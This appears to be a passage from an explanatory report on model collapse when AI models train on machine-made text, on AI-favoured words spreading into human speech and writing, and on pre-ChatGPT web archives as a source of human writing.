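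Suppose one human document in 1,000 mentions a certain custom. A model learns this frequency exactly and writes 1,000 documents, and the next model trains on those alone. The chance that none of them mentions the custom is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, in which case no later model can learn about it. If each new model repeats this process, the custom has about a 73 percent chance of disappearing within five generations.

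If developers instead add new documents to the old ones, the original document stays in the training data and the custom cannot disappear, though it may become rarer. Gerstgrasser and colleagues argued in 2024 that keeping human data in this way largely avoids the decline. Later work mostly supports them. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is unavoidable in a simple statistical model when machine-made data completely replace human data, but finds that keeping even 1 percent human data changes this result. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that accumulating human data reduces the problem, but warns that even a small amount of machine-made data can cause collapse.

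These two findings conflict less than they seem to, because researchers mean different things by "collapse". *Context Collapse* (2026) cites work that counted eight definitions. Under the strictest, a model has collapsed if machine-made data make it any worse than human data alone would have. Another requires a rapid and critical decline. A little machine-made text could therefore cause collapse under the strictest definition and still leave the model useful.

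At the end of 2025, roughly four-fifths of web pages still contained no AI text and developers could also use older archives, so the web was far from the case in which collapse is certain. However, Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-written and AI-assisted websites were 33 percent more similar to one another in meaning than other websites were. They found no significant sign that the web's factual accuracy had fallen. They also consider it an open question whether collapse happens when many different models train on one another's output, as they do on the web, rather than one model training on its own.

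Small languages face a greater risk. *The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026) argues that machine-made text can more easily overwhelm a language with little human writing online, and that collecting more is expensive. Filtering would also work worst for these languages. Open Pangram caught only 36 percent of machine-made texts in the non-English test that Visokay and colleagues used, and more than half of the non-English pages in their sample were in languages that none of their tests covered. Pages without English contained less AI text, about 17 percent in August 2026, but poor detection makes that figure less certain.

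### AI's favourite words in human speech

Some of the change may have spread to what people say without a chatbot's help. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024) examined over a million hours of recorded speech and found that, after ChatGPT's release, people more often used the words it favours. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared more than 30,000 machine learning papers with 1,000 conference talks. Words typical of AI, such as "significant", had become more common in both, though the effect on speech was only beginning.

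A conference speaker may be reading a script that a chatbot wrote, so spontaneous speech is better evidence that people have picked up words associated with AI. Some of these words might have become more popular even without chatbots. Holzwarth and colleagues note that some writers now deliberately avoid them. These fashions may fade on their own, as fashions in language often do, but no government could reverse them by decree.

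If people write more like chatbots, detectors will be more likely to mistake their work for machine-made text. Estimates of AI use based on excess words will also become less reliable, because an author who has learned to write "delve" looks the same in the statistics as one who used AI.

### What the archives preserve

Text produced after ChatGPT's release does not affect the human writing archived before it. Common Crawl has saved copies of the public web since 2008, and Visokay and colleagues used 30 of its snapshots from 2019 to 2021 as their standard for human writing. Older models had produced some of the text in those snapshots, but probably a negligible amount. Developers who want training data almost free of AI text can still use them, as can linguists studying how people wrote in 2020.

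The archives leave out pages behind logins and most of what people write inside apps. They also become outdated. A model trained only on text from before 2022 would have no information about later events, so its developer would have to add newer writing. The risk of including AI text depends on the source. In August 2026, about 6 percent of pages on American government and university domains (.gov and .edu) contained AI text, compared with nearly 30 percent of .com pages.

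People can also produce new writing known to be human. Researchers have recruited authors to write essays without AI, though the collection that Visokay and colleagues used contains only 95 such texts. Dolezal and colleagues suggest that writers could attach cryptographic proof that a person produced a text. The system would have to prevent people from copying out a chatbot's answer and certifying it as their own. It could make future writing easier to sort, but nobody can add the proof to a 2024 essay if its author kept no drafts and may not remember how much she used AI.

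No complete record exists of how people would have written without AI in the three years after ChatGPT's release. Holzwarth and colleagues had to estimate it by extending the trend from earlier years, and they warn that the estimate becomes less reliable as time passes. Better detectors might still identify most long texts written entirely by machine, which would let developers clean their training data well enough for many purposes, at some cost. But by the end of 2025 it was effectively impossible to separate the human part of the record from the rest, because so much writing mixed human and machine text and so few people had recorded how they produced it.
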